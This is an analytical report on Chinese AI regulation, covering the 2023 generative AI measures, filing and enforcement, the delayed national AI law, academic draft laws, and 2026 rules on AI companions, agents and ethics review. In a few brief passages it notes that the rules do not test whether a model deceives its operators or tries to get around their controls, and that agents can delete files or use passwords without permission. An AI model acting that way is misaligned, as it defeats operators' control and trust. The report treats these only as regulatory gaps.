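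Some of the deletions matter less than they appear to. The draft's real-identity clause referred to the Cybersecurity Law, and any requirements that law places on a service still apply without the clause. The deleted fine was small and within the ordinary ceiling for departmental rules, so the CAC could lawfully have kept it.

The July text is stricter in a few places. Providers must now report unlawful content to the authorities, and the CAC must have other agencies act against foreign services that break the rules, for example by technical means such as blocking.

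It is harder to say who brought about the changes. Another analysis from Han Kun, *平衡与发展* (2023), attributes the exclusion of research and internal use to public comments. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sudden turn from a draft centred on control to a text that took more account of innovation. The new co-signers may also have pushed for this change. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology, neither of which had signed the two earlier rules, both exist partly to promote new industries, but no published record shows what they asked for.

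### Where the duties and penalties come from

Article 1 of the measures names four statutes as their basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The April draft had named only the first three. An official Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, gives three reasons for the measures. They are meant to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping and the Party leadership, who had called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and to its risks. They are also meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to put the four statutes into practice.

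Most of the duties in the measures apply existing law to a new kind of company. Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in the document database AGORA, makes a provider responsible as a producer of online information content and, where personal information is involved, as a handler of that information. Chinese law already attached duties to both roles. A chatbot company therefore has to protect its users' data under the Personal Information Protection Law, and would still have to if the CAC repealed the measures.

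Article 21 applies the same method to penalties. An official who finds a violation must first look for a penalty in the four statutes or in other laws and administrative regulations. If there is none, the official may warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the official can order it to suspend the service.

The penalty depends heavily on which duty a company has broken. A company that leaks its users' conversations may face fines based on its turnover under the Personal Information Protection Law. If it fails to give its data labelers the training that Article 8 requires, probably no statute sets a penalty, and the likely outcome is a warning.

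The suspension order is the legally weakest part of this scheme. A departmental rule cannot create suspension of business as a penalty, yet Article 21 allows suspension where laws and administrative regulations have no provision on the violation. The CAC could argue that suspending a single service corrects a violation rather than punishing the company, but the State Council's ban on disguised penalties weakens that argument.

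A few duties also have a weak statutory basis. For example, providers must try to prevent discrimination when choosing training data, and keep minors from relying too much on their services. None of the three statutes on networks and data deals mainly with either problem. With these duties, the measures come closest to creating obligations of their own, which Article 91 of the Legislation Law does not allow a departmental rule to do.

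### How a company files a service

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase. A chatbot open to everyone is the obvious case, while the provider of a narrow tool, such as one for designing machine parts, could more easily argue that the requirements do not apply.

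For the registry, a developer submits information on how it trained and uses the algorithm, including the datasets, and a report on its own assessment of the algorithm's security. The public sees a shortened version. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app because each algorithm needed its own. For the security assessment, developers or testers they choose follow a technical standard that lists 31 risks, most of them about content. The authorities then run their own tests before the service opens, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

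Companies apply through their local cyberspace office. A service with its own model normally files with the national CAC. An app that only calls a model already on file, for instance through a programming interface, registers with the local office. Either way, the company must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally by 31 October 2026. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates a human companion. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so local registrations more than doubled in ten months. The CAC's notice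 doesn't give the number of rejected or abandoned applications, so it is impossible to tell how hard the process is to pass.

### A filing that works like a licence

A departmental rule cannot create a licence, and Article 23 of the measures requires providers to obtain a permit only where a law or administrative regulation already requires one. The draft required companies to apply for assessment "before" serving the public, which would have made the procedure look more like licensing. The CAC removed that word, and Article 17 has no such condition.

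Specialists still disagree about whether the filing is in effect a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who have observed that many AI companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices and do not need a licence. Sheehan writes that regulators in practice came to treat registration more like licensing. The separate procedures for different companies may explain part of the disagreement, since the developer of an app built on someone else's filed model has to prove far less than the developer of a new model.

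For developers of new models, Sheehan's description seems more accurate. The authorities test a service before it launches, and a company that skips the procedure risks losing access to the market. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not been filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content.

App stores add to the pressure. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. According to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), the operator told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, mentioning a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the deep synthesis rule. That licence was probably an ordinary telecoms permit rather than a filing, but the distinction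 would have mattered little to developers whose apps were removed.

Chinese legal scholars have discussed the problem well beyond AI. Wang Youhai, in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), counts about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve filings, and lists licences in the form of filings among the common abuses. In Wang's view, a true filing requires people to give the authorities information but does not forbid the activity in the meantime. The CAC's procedure would fail this test whenever a company has to wait for an official's consent before launching its service.

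Scholars also disagree about the legal nature of a filing. Liu Tianlong, in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), wants the law to treat algorithm filing as a "factual act", a step by officials that does not itself change anyone's rights. Wang rejects that classification for filings in general. The classification matters because a company can more easily challenge officials' refusal of its filing if a court accepts that the refusal affected its rights. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* finds that the rules on supervising filings are incomplete. It proposes giving the authorities clear duties to accept documents, check them against published standards for each category and tell applicants what is missing.

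### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included missing filings, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

The second phase focused on content. By early September the authorities had removed more than 5.6 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives examples such as invented disaster scenes, celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, violent cartoons for children and vulgar remakes of classic novels, but none of a model behaving dangerously by itself.

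Two weeks later the CAC published ten typical cases on network and data security, which Xinhua carried as *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Two involved AI services. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models without carrying out a security assessment. The local office issued a warning and ordered the company to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a small program inside the messaging app WeChat, without the required labels or a security assessment. The authorities ordered the program offline.

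Neither company was fined, whereas six of the eight other cases ended in fines. Those eight concerned hacked websites, stolen or exposed data, and misused personal information, and the CAC cited at least one statute in each. For the two AI cases, it cited only departmental rules and similar texts. Ten selected cases are not a fair sample, but the outcomes are what one would expect from Article 21, since the statutes provide few penalties when the only violation is a missing assessment. The Sichuan order also removed a whole service based on such lower-ranking texts, which again raises the question of whether a departmental rule can authorise that.

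Prosecutors can use criminal law against the worst content. Chambers cites the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, who is facing prosecution over pornographic material the service generated.

### Research and internal use

Under Article 2, the measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun welcomed this because developers could train and test models without complying at every step, and ordinary companies could use generative AI to make their staff more productive.

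The exclusion was a limited change, because the draft had also covered only products that served the public. But the draft listed "developing" those products as a regulated activity, which a cautious lawyer could have read as covering a model still being developed for release. The exclusion in the July text ruled out that reading.

If a developer uses a model only inside the company or offers it only to customers abroad, the measures do not require the developer to test whether the model deceives its operators or tries to get around their controls. They also do not require a developer that finds such behaviour to report it or stop using the model. The measures do not mention the publication of a model's weights, the files that allow others to run it on their own computers, and whether that counts as a service to the public is open to argument.

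Once the developer launches a public service in China, some duties also apply to how the model was developed. Article 7 governs the training data, and Article 19 lets inspectors demand an explanation of where the data came from and how the algorithm works. These provisions would help an official who suspected stolen data or political bias, but they would do little about a model that had learned to deceive. The assessment before launch deals mainly with content, and Article 14 requires reports only of illegal content and use.

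The drafters do not seem to have knowingly accepted the danger of losing control of AI. The official questions and answers list false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as the problems that generative AI had caused, but do not mention loss of control. Regulating services when they are offered to the public made sense for those four problems, since a false answer does little harm inside a laboratory.

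A wider scope would also have been harder to justify under the CAC's legal powers, because its statutes on networks and data give little basis for a duty to test unreleased models for deception. The CAC is not the main enforcer of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. A separate rule on ethics review, in force since March 2026, covers some research.

### Why the task went to the CAC

Sheehan begins by arguing that regulators first noticed AI as a problem of online content, which was the CAC's job. The evidence for this is strong. News feeds prompted the first rule, face-swap videos the second and chatbots the third, and the examples from the 2026 campaign still concern what people see on their screens.

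Concern about content does not explain everything in the rules, however. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu object to accounts that trace every Chinese policy to the Party's wish to stay in power, and argue that social and commercial pressures also shaped AI governance. The protections for couriers support their argument, since they have nothing to do with propaganda. The CAC drafted these clauses too. Once it was in charge of a rule, it could cover related subjects, with the market regulator or another ministry co-signing where necessary.

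The CAC could also reuse its existing tools. Each rule since 2021 has relied on the registry, and the CAC now files AI companions and models on phones in much the same way as chatbots. The first rule created the registry, so the registry cannot explain why the CAC got that rule. Chen and Xu's account helps explain this by showing that older methods of internet control, such as identity checks and content moderation, were also adapted to AI. The CAC was apparently not chosen for its technical expertise. When its officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the detail that company staff had to explain it with metaphors.

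Speed is a more limited explanation. The CAC took four months to go from draft to signature for recommendation algorithms, ten for deep synthesis and three for generative AI. It is a good reason to choose a departmental rule over a law, but it does not explain why the CAC should write the rule, since the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology can issue one just as fast. Speed also did not always help. Officials had worried about deepfakes since about 2017, and the resulting deep synthesis rule was out of date within a week of its signing.

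The 2023 measures cover text, images, audio and video for almost any purpose, and overlap so much with the deep synthesis rule that many companies must follow both. The recommendation rule is a better example of the narrow, single-application rules that lawyers often say China prefers, which Legal 500 calls a "small-incision" approach. This approach suits an agency whose powers come from several statutes on particular subjects, because each new rule needs only enough legal basis for its own topic.

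In July 2023 Sheehan thought that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved from online content to subjects such as self-driving cars, financial technology and frontier research. The Ministry of Science and Technology seemed a possible rival, particularly because the April draft regulated how companies trained their models. The ministry signed the final measures, but by then the drafters had softened the duties on training and excluded research. The final measures therefore dealt mostly with supervising services offered to the public, which the CAC already knew how to do.

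Three years later, the CAC still leads in that field. It runs the filings and enforcement campaigns, and Legal 500 describes it as the principal regulator of AI, with other ministries keeping to their own fields. The prediction was about other subjects, though, and it has begun to look right there. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-issued the 2026 rule on ethics review, which applies to research as well as finished services.

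## The national AI law planned since 2023

The State Council announced its plan for a national AI law in mid-2023, a few weeks before the CAC finished the measures on generative AI, but the law still does not exist. The Sichuan news outlet Cover News reported in *AI造成损害找不到责任方？* (2026) that by 30 September 2026 nobody had submitted a bill to the NPC Standing Committee, and the authorities had published neither a draft nor a timetable. Officials have kept promising the law, in wording that has changed almost every year.

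### What officials have promised

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills and regulations that ministries should work on. Its plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft "AI Law" among the bills it was "preparing to submit" (预备提请) to the Standing Committee. That is a weaker commitment than "submit" (提请), the term for bills the State Council expects to hand over during the year. Ministries had to prepare a text but had no deadline for finishing it.

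The 2025 plan no longer listed a draft law. It committed the cabinet only to "advance legislative work" on the healthy development of AI, which ministries could do through one general law, amendments to several existing laws, or a set of regulations.

In 2026 at least seven official statements dealt with the subject:

| Date | Source of the statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee | To strengthen legislative research in AI |
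| 12 March | He Rong, justice minister | To accelerate research on AI legislation |
| 11 May | State Council's plan | To accelerate "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) on AI's healthy development |
| 11 May | Standing Committee's plan | Research and drafting, with review "as circumstances allow" (视情) |
| 27 May | Wu Zeng, vice-minister of justice | To speed up research on comprehensive legislation and move it forward |
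| 31 July | Jiang Yi, spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | To speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of an NDRC department | To speed up "basic, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法) |

In their March statements, Zhao and He Rong promised only legislative research on AI. Zhao's work report to the NPC first lists the laws that the committee would "formulate" or "revise", grouped by subject. AI comes after all of them, in a separate sentence on research. Minister He Rong similarly promised regulations on airspace management within the year but only faster research on AI, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports.

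The State Council's plan in May went further and revived the idea of a comprehensive AI law. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) prints the full passage, in which the cabinet also calls for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security, supply chains and the main uses of AI. Ministries can work on these areas without waiting for a comprehensive law.

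Even so, the comprehensive law has a weaker place in the 2026 plan than the draft AI Law had in 2023. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the cabinet is "preparing to submit" a cybercrime bill this year and will submit a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, but it uses neither phrase for AI. Xinhua's short official summary in English, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

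The NDRC, the economic planning ministry, has since made the firmest statements. IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that Jiang again used the name "AI Law", which the cabinet's plans had dropped. In November, Wang Ruomeng described the future law as part of the main framework of China's AI legislation and promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported these remarks, gives no date for a bill.

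The NDRC also has a task force on the subject. On 10 July it met to exchange ideas about the legislation with scholars who had written a draft, according to Cover News. The meeting suggests that the NDRC has a part in preparing the official text, although the Standing Committee's plan assigns the work only to the "relevant parties". The CAC made none of the seven statements. A law the NDRC helped write might well put more weight on industrial growth than the CAC's rules do, but this is a guess based on the ministry's general role.

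None of the seven statements sets a date for a first reading. The next firm indication of timing will probably be the Standing Committee's plan for 2027. The committee's leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, revised it in April and published it in May. If they follow the same schedule, they will publish the 2027 plan in spring 2027. A bill that had its first reading then would pass in early 2028 if it took about ten months, the average in recent years.

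### Where AI stands in the legislature's plan

The Standing Committee's plan for 2026 sorts bills by how close they are to a vote. The 15 bills for continued review have already had at least one reading, and the full NPC had passed three of them before the committee revised the plan in April. Another 19 are due for a first reading during the year, so their drafts should be finished within months if they aren't already.

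The preparatory projects come after these 34 bills. Most are named: six new laws, including a telecommunications law, and revisions of 16 existing ones. AI appears at the end of the list, among "legislative projects" in areas that also include taxation, support for agriculture and online violence. The committee has therefore not committed itself to a law with "artificial intelligence" in its title, or even to a single law. The relevant parties are to "lose no time" in research and drafting, and the committee will review the results as circumstances allow, but the plan does not require them to finish anything in 2026.

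A project can still move faster than its place on the list suggests. The Lawyers Law was also only a preparatory project, yet the committee reviewed a draft amendment to it in August. At the same session, it gave a second reading to a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, which is not among the 34 bills or the preparatory projects. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists both reviews. The plan allows the committee to take up other bills when they are needed to carry out the Party leadership's decisions, so the list would not prevent the committee from taking up an AI law soon if the leadership wanted one.

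The legislature's procedure would not necessarily take long either. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee gave a bill on cross-border corruption its first reading on 25 August and passed it on 6 November, less than eleven weeks later. Lawmakers also voted on an international AI agreement that day, but not on a domestic AI law. A comprehensive AI law seems to be held up at an earlier stage, by the difficulty of agreeing on a text that the State Council is willing to submit.

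### Self-driving cars reach the legislature first

A draft law covering one use of AI, autonomous vehicles, did get a first reading in 2026. On 25 August He Rong presented the State Council's draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which has a separate chapter on these vehicles. People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) describes the main provisions.

An autonomous car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and then be registered, before it could drive in traffic. If it broke a traffic rule, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation. The Ministry of Public Security would lead work on the detailed procedure. Manufacturers and importers would also be responsible for the car's safety on the road and its network and data security, and could not make false or exaggerated claims about what it can do by itself.

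Automated driving is an easier subject for a statute than AI in general, partly because China already has a traffic law, a ministry that enforces it and a system for registering vehicles. The new chapter fits into that law and settles questions the law raises about which cars may use the road and who is responsible for an offence when nobody is driving. The compulsory test looks much like a licence, so a ministry could hardly introduce it by departmental rule.

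Officials also had years of autonomous driving trials to draw on. Wang and colleagues use autonomous driving as a case study of how Chinese regulation moves from local experiments to national standards. Regulators could watch test cars in a few cities before they wrote national rules. They have no equally simple way to try out rules for a general-purpose model, which people across the country can use for thousands of tasks as soon as it is released.

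A second, smaller AI provision in the draft would bar internet platforms from using algorithms to force, encourage or tolerate traffic violations by the people who work for them. This would move part of the protection for couriers in the CAC's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms into a statute.

### What scholars would put in the law

There is no official draft, so the most detailed evidence of what an AI law might contain comes from three groups of legal scholars who have published complete drafts of their own. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released its "model law" in August 2023 and has since updated it to version 4.0. Scholars from seven institutions, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published their draft in March 2024. Zhejiang University published its draft of 99 articles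 on 24 September 2026.

Some such drafts feed directly into official bills, while others come to nothing. Graham Webster, in the introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), gives the example of the Personal Information Protection Law. A government office asked CASS scholars to work on the subject, and they produced a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the scholars' text survived in the 2021 law.

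The three groups differ most in how they would decide which AI needs special control. The CASS team's first version would require a government permit to develop or release any type of AI on a "negative list". Foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and others adapt to many uses, would also need a yearly report on their social responsibility from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. Two other articles require human control of AI, including when it operates by itself. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, sees these provisions as a response to risks from the most advanced models. But Zhou finds the draft "hazy" on how officials would draw up the list and how it would fit with the science ministry's ethics reviews.

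Zhang Linghan's group would concentrate supervision on what it calls "critical AI". In Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, as translated by CSET, this category includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. A model could therefore fall under the stricter rules because of its size, even if its developer had not used it for anything dangerous.

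The Zhejiang scholars reject that approach. They would sort AI into three levels by the impact of the task it performs, and would presume a high impact in areas such as health, personal freedom, education, employment, social security and law enforcement. Officials could not rely solely on a model's size, computing power or a single overall score to decide whether it was high-impact, whether it could enter the market, or who was liable. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, argued at the launch that the danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how mature its understanding is and the task people give it.

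This reasoning works well for a medical program that doctors trust too much. It works less well for a frontier model that is dangerous because of its general abilities. If a developer had trained such a model but had not yet given it any task in a high-impact field, the Zhejiang draft would apparently not put it in the top level. The draft does deal with control of AI in physical systems. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to be able to take over by hand, without relying on the AI to make the switch, and makers of humanoid robots would have to test for uncontrolled movement and install an emergency stop. It also prohibits four kinds of AI outright:

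- systems that manipulate or exploit children, older people or people with cognitive impairments
- systems whose main function is emotional or cognitive manipulation
- unauthorised social scoring that limits people's access to work, travel or education
- systems outside the military that can identify targets and attack them by themselves

The Zhejiang scholars offer the most detailed plan for liability. They divide the parties into developers, providers, deployers and users, and base each party's duties on how much control it actually has over the system. Providers and deployers of high-impact systems would have to buy liability insurance, and the authorities could suspend those that did not. If nobody could identify the party responsible, or if that party could not pay in full, a state relief fund would compensate the victim. Cover News compares this to China's existing system for road accidents,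 which includes compulsory insurance and a public fund.

Providers of foundation models could be jointly liable for harm. Those who publish an open-source model would normally be exempt if they had documented it and warned of its risks, unless they hid a serious defect or took a real part in illegal use. A person who claimed that an AI system had discriminated against them would have to produce some evidence, and the company would then have to justify the difference in treatment. Zhang and Yang also list situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. They would allow developers to train on copyrighted works in most cases, whereas the Zhejiang drafters left that question to existing law and the courts.

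The choice of regulator may be the hardest political question, but it gets less attention than one might expect. The CASS model law would create a national AI office, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The Zhejiang draft leaves important decisions, such as which systems need insurance and for how much, to the "relevant departments" of the State Council. That wording would let the ministries keep their current division of work. A new office would have to take some of that work from the CAC and others, unless it only coordinated them.

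The CAC cannot use a departmental rule to introduce the permits that the CASS team proposes, or the compulsory insurance and changed burden of proof that the Zhejiang scholars propose.

### Why there is still no bill

The government has not explained why the draft AI law it was preparing in 2023 has not appeared. Commentators and scholars offer four main reasons, some with stronger evidence than others.

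The best-documented explanation for the delay is a preference for narrow rules. CCTV reports that Wu Zeng, at the press conference in May, praised "small, fast and agile" (小快灵) legislation as a way to respond quickly to new problems. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS's law institute, told Legal Daily that China is following the same policy for AI, regulating particular fields first and writing a unified law when conditions are ripe. Wu Xuan of Shanghai Normal University speaks of "small steps, run quickly". These statements show that officials and scholars close to them approve of the method, but not that it caused the delay, because the State Council was already using narrow rules when it announced the law in 2023. Officials may have turned to this explanation after the project had slowed for other reasons.

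Many writers also point to the speed of technical change. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) reports that several experts mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to regulate early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, the technology has spread and is hard to change. The history of the personal information law supports the worry that a text can go out of date before it passes, as does that of the CASS model law, which has gone through four versions in about three years. But fast change is a reason to write a general law with few technical details, rather than no law at all. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 amid the same changes.

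Concern for industry is common in the debate. Zhi wants the law to put innovation and development first. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, warn that China could harm innovation by treating too many matters as security questions. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), companies complain of overlapping compliance duties, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms, and the Zhejiang scholars tried to respond to these complaints. The scholars had visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou and several large internet firms to ask what was holding back their growth and expansion abroad.

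The official phrase "healthy development" and the NDRC's part in the work also fit the explanation that leaders held the law back to protect companies, but this remains an inference. The complaints concern existing rules, and a single law could reduce the overlap between them. The chapter on self-driving cars also shows that the government does not object to regulating an AI industry by statute. That chapter would give manufacturers new duties but also a legal way to put their cars on the road.

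Rivalry between ministries has the least direct evidence. A comprehensive law would have to settle which body leads, and every ministry that regulates AI could lose authority as a result. Xu and Zhang list the lack of a clear regulator as one of five flaws in China's AI lawmaking. Procuratorate Daily complains that risks spanning several fields go unaddressed when each department looks after its own. Both sources describe a division of work but not a dispute over it, and no official has acknowledged one. The cabinet could also avoid choosing a lead body by leaving powers with the "relevant departments", as the Zhejiang scholars do.

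The four reasons can all be true at once. Because the State Council already has working rules, it loses little by waiting, so even moderate disagreement between ministries or moderate worry about industry could delay the bill.

### A law now or a law later

Most Chinese legal scholars who write about an AI law want one at some point. When the CASS group and Zhang Linghan's group published their drafts in 2024, a journal invited members of both to a written debate, published as Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). The editors wrote that faster legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still disputed.

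Supporters of early legislation often point first to the low legal rank of the current rules. In Procuratorate Daily, Hangzhou lawyer Zeng Lin uses copyright as an example. The 2023 measures forbid AI companies to infringe intellectual property when training models. Because the measures are only a departmental rule, a court can use them to help decide how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct basis for finding an infringement. An author who sues an AI company therefore has to rely on a copyright law that has no provision on training. Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, considers comprehensive legislation necessary in the long run and, at the NPC's 2026 session, called for steady progress on it.

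Zhi Zhenfeng makes the main case for waiting, arguing that a general law written too early would have to cover so many industries that it might contain little beyond principles. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well the existing rules work. Court cases and local legislation can supply some of this knowledge. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in the state news magazine Liaowang, likewise describes local AI legislation as scouting the way for future national rules on AI safety.

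Nobody can say when these conditions have been met. AI will keep changing, and a legislature that waits until it understands the technology's "inherent laws" could wait indefinitely. Waiting also does not fix a shortcoming Zhi sees in the present system, which is that departmental rules have less authority and are harder to enforce than higher-level law. Zhi wants to move algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments into higher-level law over the next three to five years.

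Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University doubts that one large statute is the right tool. Li would mostly amend existing laws in each field, see how the changes work and amend them again. If China does pass a comprehensive law, Li thinks it should regulate AI companies without being a full code of rights and liabilities. Li also warns against both a "superstition" about risk levels and a "worship of hard law". This directly challenges the Zhejiang draft, which has three levels of impact and a long list of liability rules. Liu Yanhong of the China University of Political Science and Law takes a position between the two, arguing that a single law does not suit the speed of China's AI development but that scattered rules cannot deal with the risks systematically. Liu thinks the legislature should therefore coordinate general and specific laws.

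Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggests a statute that would name the values and interests everyone in the industry must take into account, and settle which body decides which questions and by what procedure. Such a law would be less likely to go out of date, because lawmakers would not need to predict what models will be able to do in five years. But they would have to divide powers between the ministries, which may be the question holding up the bill.

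The State Council could achieve some of these aims without the NPC by moving filing and safety assessment into an administrative regulation. Until either body acts, companies will mostly get their new AI duties from departmental rules, as they did several times in 2026.

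## The 2026 rules on AI companions, agents and research ethics

Between March and May 2026, Chinese ministries issued three texts on subjects that the 2023 measures covered only partly or not at all. The CAC led the work on two of them. One regulates chatbots that act as friends, relatives or partners, and the other gives guidance on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the work on the third, a set of measures on ethics review that applies to AI research, including work that never reaches the public.

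Only the companion rule is clearly a departmental rule.

| | Companion rule | Agent guidelines | Ethics review measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC, with the NDRC and the ministries or agencies for industry, public security and market regulation | CAC, NDRC, industry ministry | Industry ministry and nine others, including the science ministry and the CAC |
| Date | 10 April 2026; in force 15 July | 8 May 2026 | Dated 20 March 2026; published 2 April |
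| Legal rank | Departmental rule | Normative document | Probably a normative document |
| Cited basis | Cybersecurity, data and personal information laws; regulation on minors online | State Council's "AI+" opinions of 2025 | Law on Scientific and Technological Progress; ethics policies of 2022 and 2023 |
| Covers | Companion services offered to the public | Development and use of agents | Research and development that may raise ethical risks |
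| Sanctions of its own | Warnings, suspension, fines up to 200,000 yuan | None | None |

### The rule on AI companions

The CAC followed its usual process for this rule. It published the consultation draft on its own on 27 December 2025, took comments until 25 January, and added four co-signers to the final text. The rule covers services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching and scientific research, unless they involve such interaction.

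The draft did not require the emotional interaction to be ongoing, so it could have covered many ordinary chatbots. It also called for supervision to "prevent misuse and loss of control", a phrase the CAC removed from the final text. Because the rule was about companionship, the phrase probably referred to poorly controlled services, not to an AI system escaping its operators' control.

Much of the final rule extends the CAC's existing controls on content. Article 8 repeats bans on subversion, pornography and rumours, and adds one on content that encourages self-harm or suicide, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The article also regulates how a service treats a user over time. Providers may not flatter users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate users into unreasonable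 decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 forbids providers to make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service.

Several duties follow from this concern:

- Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must end the session promptly when a user asks to leave.
- If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
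- Providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, and need a parent's consent to offer any other companion service to a child under 14.
- Providers need separate consent to train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

A provider must also carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office. It must do this when it launches a service or adds a companion function, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises companies to submit the report before launch. The rule does not contain the word "before", but it requires app stores to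 check an app's assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A developer that delays the assessment might therefore be unable to distribute its app.

A provider that discovers a major safety risk must restrict the service's functions or suspend it, and keep records. The article that sets out these duties does not require the provider to report the risk to the authorities. However, a risk that may affect national security or the public interest is also grounds for a new assessment, and the assessment report goes to the provincial office.

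The rule has a firmer legal basis for protecting children than for protecting adults. Article 1 cites the administrative regulation on the protection of minors online and three other texts, none of which deals mainly with emotional dependence. The draft had cited eight laws and regulations, starting with the Civil Code, whose protection of personality rights might have partly supported the provisions on manipulation. The final text drops the Civil Code, although the words "and other laws and administrative regulations" could still cover it.

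Officials must first look for a penalty in existing laws and administrative regulations, as under the 2023 measures. If they find none, they can issue a warning, order a correction and require the provider to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered life or health and caused harm.

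The CAC dropped its own fines from the generative AI measures in 2023, but it set these maximum fines at the State Council's ceiling for departmental rules. They are still small for a service with a million users. An order to stop the service would hurt the provider far more, but as in 2023, it is doubtful whether a departmental rule can authorise one.

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rule also leaves key concepts and the identity of the regulated parties unclear. They would give different duties to companies that provide a companion directly and those that provide it indirectly. They object to the rule's single standard for deciding who is vulnerable, and would take users' mental condition into account. Under the current rule, a lonely or depressed adult gets special help only after showing signs of dependence or crisis.

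### The guidelines on AI agents

An agent can do harm without producing forbidden content, for example by deleting the wrong files, paying the wrong person or using a password without permission. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry addressed such problems in their 8 May 2026 "implementation opinions" on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls these opinions guidelines.

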